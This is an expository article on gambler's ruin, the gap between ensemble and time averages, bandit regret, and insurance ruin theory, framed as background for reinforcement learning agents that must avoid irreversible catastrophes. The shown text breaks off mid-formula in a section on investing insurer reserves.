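# Gambler's ruin, the Kelly criterion and non-ergodic growth as models for learning agents that must avoid catastrophe

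## Ruin, averages and learning agents: the basic ideas

Many computer programs learn by trial and error. They try each available action, observe the reward, and gradually favor the actions with the highest rewards. An early mistake causes a loss, but the program learns from it and makes up the loss with later gains. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, object that nobody wants a surgical robot to try all possible behaviors, since some of its mistakes would be irreparable. How should an agent learn when it can't recover from some mistakes?

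Gamblers, insurers and investors have long worked on a version of this question in which only money is at stake. A gambler who has lost the last coin cannot play the next round, however good its odds, and an insurer whose reserve has run out cannot wait for a year with few claims. Mathematicians call it ruin when a process hits a level, such as zero wealth or zero reserve, from which it cannot continue. The same literature also covers fortunes that shrink towards zero without ever reaching it, even while the average over all players keeps rising.

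### Random walks and barriers

A random walk is a quantity that changes by a random step each round, with each step independent of the earlier ones. For example, if a gambler starts with 3 dollars and bets 1 dollar per round on a fair coin, the gambler's money might go 3, 4, 3, 2, 3.

An absorbing barrier is a state that a process cannot leave once it gets there. Zero is such a barrier for a gambler who cannot borrow money, and the chance of reaching it within three rounds is one in eight.

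The order of wins and losses matters because of the barrier. Seven wins followed by three losses leave the gambler with 7 dollars. Three losses followed by seven wins would add up to the same amount, but a gambler without credit is out after the third round. A classical formula gives the chance of ruin from the starting money, the target and the odds.

### Expected value and the typical outcome

The expected value of a gamble is the sum of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The typical outcome can be very different. A lottery ticket with a 1 percent chance of winning 1,000 dollars has an expected value of 10 dollars, but it has a 99 percent chance of winning nothing.

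Over many rounds, the gap depends a good deal on whether changes add or multiply. An additive process gains or loses amounts that do not depend on its current level, as when a player wins 50 dollars on heads and loses 40 on tails. A multiplicative process scales its current level up or down, as when a player gains 50 percent of their total money on heads and loses 40 percent of it on tails. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) uses the percentage game as its main example, with a starting sum of 100.

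The two games are identical in the first round. The player ends with either 150 or 60 dollars, an average of 105. The table shows both games over 100 rounds, assuming the player of the fixed-amount game can borrow.

| | Fixed amounts (+50 or −40 dollars) | Percentages (+50% or −40%) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected holding after 100 rounds | 600 dollars | about 13,150 dollars |
| Holding after 50 heads and 50 tails | 600 dollars | about 52 cents |
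| Chance of being ahead of the start | about 86% | about 14% |

In the percentage game, one head and one tail, in either order, multiply a player's money by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so a player with average luck loses a tenth every two rounds. The expected value still grows because a few lucky players hold enormous sums. About one player in 25,000 throws at least 70 heads in 100 rounds and ends with at least some 47 million dollars. Baumann and colleagues show that the gap between the average and the typical result appears as early as the second round, when the four equally likely results are 225, 90, 90 and 36 dollars. The average of these is just over 110 dollars, although three of the four are losses.

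The expected value is also called the ensemble average, because it averages over all possible histories at one moment. A single player experiences the time average, which is taken along one history. A quantity is ergodic when the two averages are equal.

### States, actions, rewards and discounting

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with agents which learn from rewards. Its standard model is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent observes a state (the situation it is in), chooses an action and receives a number, the reward. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the current state and the action. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing: *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) defines it as a probability distribution over actions for each state. The usual aim is a policy that maximizes the expected sum of discounted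 rewards,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}r_t\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. A small $\gamma$ makes the agent favor immediate rewards. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a point that arrives ten steps from now counts for about a third of a point today.

Baumann and colleagues give an example in which the choice of average determines whether the agent survives. A delivery robot earns 100 points per delivery and loses 1 point per time step. The direct route takes 10 steps but goes through a crowd, where there is a 1 percent chance per trip that someone destroys the robot. The safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route earns more on average, about 89 points per trip compared with 80. But a robot that always takes it has only a 37 percent chance of completing 100 trips, and if it keeps running indefinitely, it is practically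 certain to be destroyed.

The per-trip average leaves out the main loss from destruction, which is every later delivery. The safe route has the higher expected total from the 23rd trip on. Discounting can reverse the ranking again. If the designers apply a discount factor of 0.95 once per trip, the safe route has the higher value over an unlimited run, 1,600 points against roughly 1,500. At 0.9, the direct route has the higher value, about 817 points against 800, even though a robot that keeps taking it will eventually be destroyed.

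Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, describe this limit on foresight as an effective horizon, the number of steps after which the remaining discount weights make up no more than a chosen small fraction of the total. About 90 percent of the weight falls within the next 22 steps when the discount factor is 0.9, and within the next 230 when it is 0.99.

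### Exploration, bandits and regret

The robot's designers knew the 1 percent figure, but a learning agent usually has to discover such numbers by exploring, which means choosing actions for what they may reveal as well as for their likely reward. The simplest setting for studying exploration is the bandit problem, named after the "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) describes a basic version in which an algorithm chooses one of $K$ options, or arms, in each of $T$ rounds. Each arm gives a random reward between 0 and 1, drawn from its own fixed distribution, and the algorithm sees only the reward of the arm it chose.

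Regret measures what ignorance costs. It is the reward lost by comparison with a stated benchmark, here an arm with the highest mean reward $\mu^*$, played in every round:

$$R(T) = \mu^* T - \sum_{t=1}^{T}\mu(a_t),$$

where $\mu(a_t)$ is the mean reward of the arm chosen in round $t$. If two arms pay 0.6 and 0.5 on average and the algorithm tries each 100 times, the tries of the worse arm cost 10 points in all. If it then settles on the better arm, its regret stays at 10 however long it plays.

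Slivkins analyzes this method, called explore-first. The algorithm tries each of two arms $N$ times and then plays the one with the better record. The trial phase adds at most $N$ to the regret, because it pulls the worse arm $N$ times and each of those pulls adds at most 1. Each later round adds at most something on the order of $\sqrt{\log T/N}$, because after $N$ tries the observed averages are very probably that close to the true ones. If $N$ is near $T^{2/3}$, the bounds for the two phases are about equal, and total regret also grows like $T^{2/3}$ apart from a logarithmic factor. This regret is sublinear, meaning it grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average regret per round falls toward zero.

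### Why a regret guarantee needs recoverable mistakes

That argument depends on the limit on rewards in two ways. The limit bounds the regret from the trial phase, and it keeps regret from exceeding $T$ even if the trials badly mislead the algorithm, which happens with probability on the order of $1/T^4$. Neither step works if a single pull can lose any amount. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study a model in which losses can be arbitrarily large and the agent may decline to act. They construct a case in which every algorithm that always acts in the first round has infinite expected regret. Optimism under uncertainty, a common rule by which an agent treats each poorly known option as if it were as good as the evidence allows, is a bad guide there because it relies on later gains to make up for early errors.

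Where actions change the state, limited rewards are no longer enough, because an agent can get stuck somewhere bad. Some theorists therefore reset the agent to a starting state at regular intervals, while others require that it can get from any state to any other. Tuynman and Ortner (2022), in *Transfer in Reinforcement Learning via Regret Bounds for Learning Agents*, make the second assumption so that the agent can always recover after taking a wrong action once. They measure how hard recovery can be by the diameter $D$, which is the largest expected number of steps needed to get from one state to another by the fastest route. For a well-known optimistic algorithm with $S$ states and $A$ actions, regret is guaranteed to be at most about $DS\sqrt{AT}$, again apart from logarithmic factors. This guarantee weakens as $D$ grows, and if there is even one state from which the agent cannot return,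 $D$ is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing.

Researchers often call an environment ergodic when every state can be reached from every other. This differs from the agreement of averages described above. Cohen and colleagues remark that there is no real danger in such an environment. Most physical systems are not ergodic in this sense, and according to *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012), they would break before any reasonable exploration had taken place.

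Without a condition like this, no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes an environment in which one action leads to a reward of 0 forever and another to a reward of 1 forever. An agent that does not know which is which can only guess, and if it guesses wrong it loses a point in every later round. With even odds, the expected regret is half the number of rounds. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025). An untried action may lead to paradise or disaster, so the agent cannot safely ignore it or try it.

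Some theorists avoid the difficulty by comparing the agent with the best policy from its current state, which leaves past errors out of the comparison. Plaut and colleagues point out that an agent in "hell" would then count as performing perfectly, because nothing it could do there would earn more reward. This seems a poor way to measure the success of a machine that has just crashed.

Sublinear regret would be too weak a guarantee in any case. In their 2024 paper, Plaut and colleagues define the payoff of a round as the chance of avoiding catastrophe in it, where a catastrophe is an irreversible outcome that no later reward can make up for. The chance of surviving all rounds is then the product of these payoffs, which can approach zero even as the average payoff improves. Suppose the risk is 1/2 in the first round, 1/3 in the second, 1/4 in the third and so on. The average risk per round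 falls toward zero, but the chance of surviving 99 rounds is 1 percent. With risks of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the chance of survival never drops below one half. A cautious learner needs the total risk to stay small, which is a much stronger requirement than a falling average.

### Hitting a barrier and shrinking without one

Baumann and colleagues present the delivery robot and the percentage coin game as cases of one phenomenon, and in both, the average over many runs is a misleading guide to a single run. But the dangers differ, and people often confuse them. The robot works perfectly until the trip that destroys it. It faces a barrier, like a gambler who can lose the last coin or an insurer whose reserve can run out. The player of the percentage game never hits a barrier, because 60 percent of any positive sum is still positive, so the player's holding just shrinks.

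Expected value also fails differently in the two examples. Adding up the robot's expected points without discounting is enough to show that the direct route is a bad choice. The same method doesn't help in the percentage game, because staking everything gives the highest expected holding after any number of rounds.

A larger starting sum helps against a barrier. A gambler who bets 1 dollar at a time at favorable odds is much safer with 300 dollars than with 3, and an insurer can likewise hold a larger reserve. A larger sum does not help against shrinking, because a millionaire who stakes everything loses the same tenth after one heads and one tails as a player with 100 dollars. A smaller stake does help. A player who bets only a quarter of the holding multiplies it by 1.125 on heads and by 0.9 on tails, so one of each gives a gain of 1.25 percent and the typical fortune grows.

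If the robot takes the direct route on every second trip, it lasts about twice as long on average, but it is still practically certain to be destroyed over an unlimited run. To avoid this, it has to give up the route or use it so rarely that the total risk stays small.

The confusion may arise partly because one process can carry both dangers. The typical player of the fixed-amount game does well, but if the casino closes any account that falls to zero or below, one player in eight is out after three rounds. The percentage game also has a barrier if the casino sets a minimum bet. If the minimum is 1 dollar, a player who starts with 100 dollars, stakes everything each time and has average luck can no longer play after about 90 rounds.

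## Gambler's ruin

In 1656 Blaise Pascal set Pierre de Fermat a problem that he doubted Fermat could solve. A third person throws three dice for two players. One player scores a point when the total is 11, the other when it is 14, but if the opponent already has points, the scorer takes one away from the opponent instead of gaining one. The first to hold 12 points wins. Fermat answered at once that the player who scores on 11 could wager 1,156 against 1, but not 1,157. Pierre de Carcavi, a friend of Fermat, described the exchange to the Dutch mathematician Christiaan Huygens in a letter that appears in English in *Correspondence of Huygens Regarding Games of Chance* (2009).

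Huygens replied two weeks later with a general rule. Three dice can show 11 in 27 ways and 14 in 15 ways, so the odds on any throw that counts are 9 to 5 in favor of 11. For a game to 12 points, he raised both numbers to the twelfth power, which gives odds of 282,429,536,481 to 244,140,625. He printed the problem in 1657 at the end of his treatise *De Ratiociniis in Ludo Aleae*. In this version, each player starts with 12 tokens and they play until one of them holds all 24. He gave the answer but left readers to work out the method. A player who wins 64 percent of the throws that count ends up with all the tokens 99.9 percent of the time.

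### The chance of ruin

Suppose a gambler starts with $i$ units of money, bets one unit per round, wins each round with probability $p$, and stops at 0 or at a target of $N$ units. Siegrist, in *How to Gamble If You Must*, works from the observation that after each round the game simply starts over with a different sum. If $u_i$ is the chance of ruin from $i$ units, then

$$u_i = p\,u_{i+1} + (1-p)\,u_{i-1},$$

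with $u_0 = 1$ and $u_N = 0$. Rearranging gives

$$u_i - u_{i+1} = r\,(u_{i-1} - u_i), \qquad r = \frac{1-p}{p}.$$

Each extra unit of starting money therefore lowers the chance of ruin by $r$ times as much as the unit before it. The $N$ reductions form a geometric series that adds up to 1, and the reductions still to come after unit $i$ add up to

$$u_i = \frac{r^i - r^N}{1 - r^N}.$$

In a fair game $r$ equals 1 and each unit the gambler starts with lowers the chance of ruin by the same amount, so $u_i = 1 - i/N$. A gambler who starts with 10 units and plays until reaching 100 or losing everything is ruined nine times in ten. When both players start with the same number of tokens, the formula reduces to odds of $r^i$ to 1. *Solution to Huygen's Fifth Exercise* (Pulskamp, 2009) uses this result to recover Huygens's answer.

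A gambler with no target stops only when ruined. If $p$ exceeds one half, $r^N$ approaches zero as $N$ grows, and the chance of ruin is $r^i$. If $p$ is one half (a fair game) or less, ruin is certain, though it may take a long time. Siegrist shows that a fair game with a target lasts $i(N-i)$ rounds on average. A gambler with one unit and a target of 100 therefore plays an average of 99 rounds, although half of such gamblers go broke in the first. Without a target, the average length of a fair game is infinite.

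### The martingale argument

A second derivation makes it easier to see why no stopping rule can beat a fair game. A gambler's money in a fair game is a martingale, a process whose expected next value, given everything that has happened so far, equals its present value. According to the optional stopping theorem, a martingale's expected value when it stops equals its starting value, as long as the gambler cannot see the future and certain conditions hold. One sufficient condition is that the process stays between fixed limits until it stops. The gambler's money stays between 0 and $N$, so the theorem applies. The expected final amount is $N$ times the chance of reaching $N$, and it must equal the starting amount $i$, so the chance of reaching $N$ is $i/N$.

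In a biased game the money itself drifts up or down, but $r$ raised to the power of the money does not. From a holding of $x$, its expected value after one more round is

$$p\,r^{x+1} + (1-p)\,r^{x-1} = r^x\big[(1-p) + p\big] = r^x.$$

This quantity starts at $r^i$ and ends at 1 if the gambler goes broke and at $r^N$ if the gambler reaches the target. So $r^i = u_i + (1-u_i)\,r^N$, which gives the same formula as before.

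### Measuring the reserve in bets

The table shows the chance of eventual ruin for a gambler who has an edge and no target.

| Chance of winning a round | 1 unit | 10 units | 100 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 96% | 67% | 1.8% |
| 0.55 | 82% | 13% | about 2 in a billion |
| 0.60 | 67% | 1.7% | practically zero |

A gambler with a slim edge and 100 units is about as safe as one with ten times the edge and 10 units. For small edges, the chance of ruin is close to $e^{-4\varepsilon i}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the amount by which $p$ exceeds one half and $i$ is the gambler's reserve in units. This approximation depends only on the product of the edge and the reserve, so doubling either one has the same effect.

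The protection a reserve gives depends on how many bets it covers, though, not on its size in dollars. At $p = 0.51$, a gambler with 1,000 dollars who bets 10 dollars at a time has a 1.8 percent chance of ruin. Betting 100 dollars at a time raises that chance to 67 percent.

Most of the risk of ruin comes early. A gambler who starts with 10 units and has $p = 0.51$ has a 67.0 percent chance of eventually going broke, and a 66.4 percent chance of doing so before reaching 100 units. A gambler who reaches 100 units is very unlikely to go broke later.

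### Small bets and bold bets

Playing an unfavorable game is usually foolish, but Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage, whose 1965 book is the classic work on the subject, imagined someone with a reason to play. In Shepp's (2009) retelling, the mafia will kill a debtor who fails to repay. The debtor has part of the money and access to a casino, and wants the highest possible chance of reaching the full sum.

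A short calculation shows how large the bets should be. Each dollar staked changes the gambler's expected holding by $2p - 1$ dollars, and the gambler finishes with either 0 or $N$. If $S$ is the expected total of all the stakes, then

$$\text{chance of reaching } N = \frac{i + (2p-1)\,S}{N}.$$

In an unfavorable game $2p-1$ is negative, so the gambler should bet as little money in total as possible. In a favorable game the gambler should bet as much in total as possible, which takes many small bets. The table gives the chance of turning 50 dollars into 100 in a game that slightly favors the gambler and on red at American roulette, where $p$ is 9/19.

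| Stake per round | $p = 0.51$ | Roulette ($p \approx 0.474$) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 dollar | 88% | 0.5% |
| 10 dollars | 55% | 37% |
| 50 dollars | 51% | 47% |

The roulette player who bets a dollar at a time stakes about 940 dollars on average before the game ends. The casino keeps an average of a nineteenth of that, which is nearly all of the player's initial 50 dollars.

Siegrist compares two gamblers who start with the same amount of money and bet on the same sequence of games, one staking 1 dollar per game and the other 2. When the 2-dollar gambler goes broke or reaches the target, the 1-dollar gambler has lost or won only half as much and is still playing. Smaller bets prolong the game, which favors whichever side has the edge.

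Dubins and Savage proved that in an unfavorable even-money game no strategy beats bold play, in which the gambler always stakes the entire holding, or just enough to reach the target if that is less. Someone with 30 dollars who needs 80 first bets all 30. After a win the gambler has 60 and bets only 20, so that a loss leaves 40 for another try. At roulette this succeeds about 34 percent of the time, while bets of 1 dollar succeed about 0.5 percent of the time. Siegrist describes infinitely many other optimal strategies, some of which last much longer.

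The result also depends on the casino's rules. Heath, Pruitt and Sudderth (1972), in *Subfair red-and-black with a limit*, showed that bold play can be suboptimal when the house caps the size of a bet. Schweinsberg (2004), in *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted*, explains why, using whole-dollar bets. Suppose the target is 100, the cap is 30 and the gambler has 49. If he bets 30 and loses, he has 19, and three wins in a row then take him only to 98. If he bets 29 and loses, he has 20, and three wins in a row take him to 100. If wins are rare enough, needing one fewer win after a loss is worth more than the extra dollar from winning the first bet.

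According to Schweinsberg, Sheldon Ross proved that betting the minimum every time is optimal in favorable games with a minimum stake. If there is no minimum, a gambler with an edge can reach any target with certainty, for instance by always betting a small enough share of their current holding. The Kelly criterion is a rule for choosing such a share.

Bold play maximizes only the chance of reaching the target, so it treats any final amount below the target, even 79 dollars, as no better than nothing. The debtor may see it that way, but anyone who would be glad to keep the 30 dollars would do better not to bet.

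### Doubling after a loss

In a popular betting system, confusingly also called the martingale, the gambler doubles the stake after every loss. The first win recovers all earlier losses plus one unit, and the gambler starts again with a stake of one unit.

A gambler who bets 1 unit, doubles the bet after each loss and stops at the first win can cover six losses in a row with 63 units, since 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 63. With a fair coin, the gambler wins 1 unit with probability 63/64 and loses 63 with probability 1/64. Doubling replaces frequent small losses with a rare large one, but the average gain is still zero, as the optional stopping theorem requires.

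At American roulette the chance of six straight losses is about 2.1 percent, and the gambler loses 0.36 units per attempt on average. With 1,023 units the gambler goes broke only after ten straight losses, but the average loss per attempt rises to 0.67 units because the stakes are larger. The system is also less likely to double the gambler's money than a single bet. Turning 63 units into 126 takes 63 successful attempts in a row, which has a probability of about 26 percent, while a single bet of all 63 units has a 47 percent chance of winning.

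A gambler who doubles the bet after each loss would be certain to come out one unit ahead, even in an unfair game, if bets had no cap and credit were unlimited, which it never is for a real gambler. This does not contradict the theorem, because its conditions fail when the debt along the way has no limit.

### When the gambler does not know the odds

The choice between small and bold bets depends on whether $p$ is above or below one half, which a learner does not know at the start and may need many rounds to find out. After $n$ rounds, the observed win rate typically differs from $p$ by about $0.5/\sqrt{n}$. If $p = 0.51$, its distance from one half is twice this typical error only after about 10,000 rounds. A gambler who starts with 10 units and bets one per round at these odds has a 67 percent chance of going broke before then. Gamblers who go broke would be misled by their record, which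 has ten more losses than wins even though the game favored them.

The trouble comes from the minimum stake as much as from not knowing the win probability $p$. Berry, Heath and Sudderth (*Red-and-Black with Unknown Win Probability*, 1973) studied a gambler who wants to reach a target and can bet arbitrarily small amounts. They found strategies that do almost as well, whatever $p$ is, as the best strategy for a gambler who knows $p$. One of them plays almost boldly most of the time but switches to tiny stakes near zero. A gambler down to 1 percent of the target bets a hundredth of what remains. If the game is favorable, the holding climbs back. If it is unfavorable, betting small loses little, because the gambler already had almost no chance of reaching the target.

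A minimum stake removes this option. Berry and colleagues describe a gambler who has 5 units, needs 8 and must bet whole units. If the gambler knows $p$, a first bet of 1 unit is optimal for any value of $p$. If $p$ is equally likely to be 1/4 or 3/4, they found by computer that the best first bet is 3 units. The small bet is good only if the gambler then makes the right later bets, which depend on the unknown $p$.

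*Two-armed bandits with a goal* (Berry and Fristedt, 1979) shows that a learner near the barrier should sometimes avoid experimenting and sometimes do the opposite. In the paper's model, the gambler bets one unit per round and chooses each time between a bet with known odds and one with unknown odds.

In one of their examples, a gambler who wants to avoid ruin forever chooses between two bets. The known bet wins 60 percent of the time. The uncertain bet either never wins or wins 62.5 percent of the time, and the gambler starts out 91 percent confident that it is the better one. With 2 units, the gambler should try the uncertain bet at once. If it loses, the gambler's confidence drops to 80 percent, and the gambler should play the known bet until it has 3 units, then try again. After a second loss, confidence is 60 percent and the gambler should wait until it has 14 units. After a third loss,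 it should never try the uncertain bet again. A gambler who starts with 16 units or more can make all three trials right away. The gambler's holding therefore determines how soon it can learn about the uncertain bet, and a poor gambler may go broke while still saving for the next trial.

In another example, the known bet is fair and the unknown one either always wins or always loses. The gambler should stick to the fair bet and try the unknown one only with the last unit, provided it has a reasonable chance of being good. Suppose the gambler has 5 units, needs 10 and thinks the two cases equally likely. The gambler reaches the target 70 percent of the time by trying the unknown bet at once, and 72 percent of the time by saving it for the last unit. Waiting does no harm because, even with one unit left, a single win would show that the unknown bet always wins and can be repeated until the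 gambler reaches the target. The gambler may also get there on fair bets alone.

Berry and Fristedt had medicine in mind, where doctors keep some risky treatments for very advanced disease and use others only while the patient is still fairly healthy. For a learner with little reserve left, the right choice depends on how much one success would secure and how much harder one failure would make recovery. Berry and Fristedt's model also requires the gambler to bet in every round, whereas an agent that is free to stop, like the one Liaw and Plaut study, can keep its last unit.

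## Insurance ruin theory and heavy-tailed losses

A gambler who bets one unit per round can lose only that unit, but an insurer doesn't know whether the next claim will be for a cracked windscreen or a burned-down factory. The Swedish actuary Filip Lundberg developed a mathematical theory of this problem, starting with his 1903 doctoral thesis. The thesis was reputed to be impossible to understand, and other actuaries learned the theory mainly from Harald Cramér, who took it up in the 1930s, and his students.

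### The Cramér–Lundberg model

In the model that carries both names, an insurer starts with a reserve $u$ and collects premiums at a steady rate $c$. Claims arrive at random moments, $\lambda$ of them per unit of time on average. Their sizes $Y_1, Y_2, \dots$ are independent draws from one distribution with mean $m$. At time $t$ the reserve is

$$X_t = u + ct - \sum_{i=1}^{N_t} Y_i,$$

where $N_t$ is the number of claims so far. Ruin occurs when the reserve first falls below zero.

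The insurer's edge is the safety loading $\theta$, the proportion by which premiums exceed the average cost of claims, so that $c = (1+\theta)\lambda m$. If $\theta$ is zero or negative, ruin is certain, as it is for a gambler who plays at fair or unfavorable odds with no target at which to stop. The examples below use an average claim of 1, an average of one claim per unit of time and a loading of 0.2. The insurer takes in 1.20 for every 1.00 it expects to pay out, and a reserve of 10 covers ten average claims.

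### The adjustment coefficient and Lundberg's bound

The martingale argument for a biased game used the quantity $r^x$, whose expected value stays the same from round to round. For an insurer the corresponding quantity is $e^{-RX_t}$, and the task is to find the $R$ that keeps its expected value constant. Premiums shrink this quantity at the rate $cR$. Each claim multiplies it by $e^{RY}$, so claims enlarge it at an average rate of $\lambda(\mathbb{E}[e^{RY}]-1)$. The two effects cancel if

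$$\lambda\left(\mathbb{E}[e^{RY}] - 1\right) = cR.$$

$R = 0$ always solves this equation. As $R$ increases from zero, the left side at first rises more slowly than the right, because $\lambda m$ is less than $c$, but it curves upward. If very large claims are rare enough, the two sides are equal again at exactly one positive value of $R$, which actuaries call the adjustment coefficient.

Lundberg's bound follows almost at once. The quantity $e^{-RX_t}$ starts at $e^{-Ru}$. If the insurer survives, the reserve grows without limit and the quantity goes to 0. If the insurer fails, the reserve is negative at that moment, so the quantity is above 1. Its expected value has not changed, so the chance of ruin $\psi(u)$ can't be larger than the starting value:

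$$\psi(u) \le e^{-Ru}.$$

According to *Some applications and methods of large deviations in finance and insurance*, Hans Gerber was the first to use this martingale for ruin estimates.

Suppose claims follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, so that a claim exceeds $x$ with probability $e^{-x}$. Then $\mathbb{E}[e^{RY}] = 1/(1-R)$, and the equation becomes $1/(1-R) = 1 + 1.2R$, which gives $R = 1/6$. In this case there is also an exact answer. The exponential distribution has no memory, so the claim that ruins the insurer overshoots the reserve by an amount that is again exponential with mean 1. The martingale therefore ends at 1.2 on average when the insurer fails, and

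$$\psi(u) = \frac{1}{1.2}\,e^{-u/6}.$$

A reserve of about 26.5 average claims reduces the chance of ruin to 1 percent. Lundberg's bound alone gives 27.6, only slightly more. Each further tenfold reduction in the chance of ruin requires about 14 more average claims in reserve.

The coefficient depends on both the insurer's edge and the variability of its claims. If the loading is 0.1, $R$ falls to 1/11 and the reserve needed for a 1 percent probability of ruin rises to about 50. If the loading stays at 0.2 but every claim is exactly 1, $R$ rises to 0.35 and a reserve of 13 is enough.

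The same mathematics also describes how ruin happens. When exponentially distributed claims ruin an insurer with a large reserve, they typically arrive about 20 percent more often than usual and are about 20 percent larger. The insurer then pays out 1.44 per unit of time while taking in 1.20, so a reserve of 26.5 runs out after about 130 claims. A real company would have time to notice and raise its premiums, but the model keeps them fixed.

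The argument can work without independent claims. *An INAR(1) Risk Model with by-claims applied to the PFAS issue* (2026) derives an adjustment coefficient for a model of liability for PFAS, a group of long-lived industrial chemicals, without assuming the usual independence. The derivation still requires light-tailed claims, meaning that the probability of an extreme claim falls at least exponentially with its size.

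### The Pollaczek–Khinchine formula

A second route to the chance of ruin works whether or not an adjustment coefficient exists. Follow the lowest level the reserve has reached so far. Every so often a claim pushes the reserve to a new low, some random distance below the previous one. The insurer fails once these drops add up to more than $u$. After each new low the process starts afresh, so the chance that another will follow is always the same. It equals $1/(1+\theta)$. Therefore

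$$\psi(u) = \frac{\theta}{1+\theta}\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\left(\frac{1}{1+\theta}\right)^{n} P(L_1 + \dots + L_n > u),$$

where the drops $L_i$ are independent and

$$P(L > x) = \frac{1}{m}\int_x^\infty P(Y > y)\,dy.$$

With a loading of 0.2, the chance of another low is 5/6 and the reserve reaches five new lows on average. An insurer with no reserve fails at the first of them, so its chance of ruin is 5/6 whatever the distribution of claim sizes. Taylor notes in the actuarial journal *ASTIN Bulletin* that the sum has the same form as the total cost of a random number of claims. Actuaries can therefore compute ruin probabilities with any algorithm they already have for total claims.

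### Heavy tails and the single big jump

Now suppose that claims follow a Pareto distribution, in which a claim exceeds $x$ with probability $(1+x)^{-2}$. The mean is again 1. The median is 0.41, lower than the exponential median of 0.69, but about one Pareto claim in 120 exceeds 10, compared with one exponential claim in 22,000.

These claims have no adjustment coefficient. For any positive $R$, the factor $e^{Rx}$ eventually grows faster than $(1+x)^{-2}$ shrinks, so $\mathbb{E}[e^{RY}]$ is infinite and the equation has no positive solution. Lognormal claims, which *Ruin Probabilities for Risk Process in a Regime Switching Environment* (2021) mentions as a model for car insurance, have no coefficient either, even though their tail does not follow a power law.

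The Pollaczek–Khinchine formula still holds. When the drops have heavy tails, their sum exceeds a high level almost only when one of them does so on its own. There are $1/\theta$ drops on average, which leads to the approximation that Embrechts and Veraverbeke (1982), in *Estimates for the probability of ruin*, derived for large reserves:

$$\psi(u) \approx \frac{1}{\theta}\,P(L > u).$$

In the Pareto example $P(L>u)$ is $1/(1+u)$, so the chance of ruin is about $5/(1+u)$.

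| Chance of ruin | Reserve, exponential claims | Reserve, Pareto claims (approximation) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 26.5 | about 500 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 40.4 | about 5,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 54.2 | about 50,000 |

The approximation slightly underestimates the chance of ruin. Evaluating the full formula numerically gives a 1.1 percent chance of ruin at a reserve of 500, and the reserve needed for 1 percent is nearer 550. At a reserve of 26.5, which was enough for exponential claims, the chance of ruin is about 25 percent.

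*A note on Veraverbeke's theorem* (Zachary, 2014) gives a short proof built on the idea of one big jump. In the Pareto example, the argument is roughly that an insurer with average luck has a reserve of about $u + 0.2n$ after $n$ claims, so the next claim ruins it with probability $(1+u+0.2n)^{-2}$. Summing over all $n$ gives about $5/(1+u)$, the same result as before. Other ways of going broke contribute negligibly when $u$ is large.

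So ruin comes without the slow decline of the exponential case. The fatal claim can also come very late. An insurer that starts with a reserve of 500 and eventually fails has about an even chance of first handling 2,500 claims and doubling its reserve, so a long run of profits is weak evidence of safety.

Higher premiums also help much less when losses are heavy-tailed. If the loading doubles to 0.4, the insurer with exponential claims and a reserve of 26.5 cuts its chance of ruin from 1 percent to about 0.04 percent, while the insurer with Pareto claims and a reserve of 500 only halves its chance of ruin.

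Insurers usually reduce risk by selling more policies, and heavy tails make this less effective too. *Sharp large deviation estimates for heavy-tailed extrema* (2025) studies a portfolio that fails if its largest single claim exceeds the total premiums. For heavy-tailed claims, the chance of failure falls only as a power of the number of policies. The paper lists catastrophe and liability insurance among the lines where one claim can dominate total claims.

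### De Finetti's dividend problem

An insurer that avoids ruin in the Cramér–Lundberg model accumulates money forever, which few owners would accept. In 1957 Bruno de Finetti proposed choosing dividends to maximize their expected discounted sum up to the moment of ruin. He used a random walk that gains or loses one unit per step. According to *On optimality of the barrier strategy for a general Levy risk process* (2011), he showed that the best policy is a barrier strategy, in which the company pays out any reserves above a certain level.

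*Optimal dividend payments under a time of ruin constraint* (2014) points out that this policy makes ruin certain, however much capital the company starts with. The reserve can never grow past the chosen level, so a long enough losing streak will use it up, and such a streak is certain to occur eventually if the company operates indefinitely.

An example shows how much safety the owners give up. Suppose a company starts with 100 units, and in each round it wins one unit with probability 0.55 or loses one otherwise. It fails when it reaches zero, and its owners discount future dividends by a factor of 0.99 per round. If it never paid a dividend, its chance of ever failing would be about 2 in a billion. The policy that maximizes expected discounted dividends is to keep at most 7 units, so the company pays out 93 immediately and lasts about 100 more rounds on average. The expected discounted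 dividends are about 102 units. If the company kept up to 30 units instead, it would last about 22,000 rounds on average, but the expected discounted dividends would fall to about 83 units.

More patient owners keep more money in the company. At a discount factor of 0.999, the best level is 28 units, and the company lasts about 15,000 rounds on average. It still fails eventually, as it does at any discount factor below 1. Discounting has the same effect on the delivery robot's choice of route.

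For the full Cramér–Lundberg model, the best policy is in general a band strategy, under which the company may pay out money at one reserve level but save it at a higher one. *Optimal Dividend Problem* (2020) attributes this solution to Gerber. With exponential claims, it reduces to a single barrier. The 2014 paper adds a constraint on the time of ruin and solves that version for exponential claims. Under the constraint, the owners accept lower dividends so that the company survives longer, which they would never do if they were only maximizing dividends.

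### Investing the reserve

Insurers also invest their reserves, and this can undo the protection of light-tailed claims. Frolova, Kabanov and Pergamenshchikov (2002), in *In the insurance business risky investments are dangerous*, put the whole reserve into an asset with mean return $a$ and volatility $\sigma$, whose price follows a geometric Brownian motion. This is the standard model of a price that moves by random percentages. They set $\rho = 2a/\sigma^2$ and found that, for large reserves and some constant $K$,

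$$\psi(u) \sim K u^{1-\rho} \quad \text{if } \rho > 1,$$

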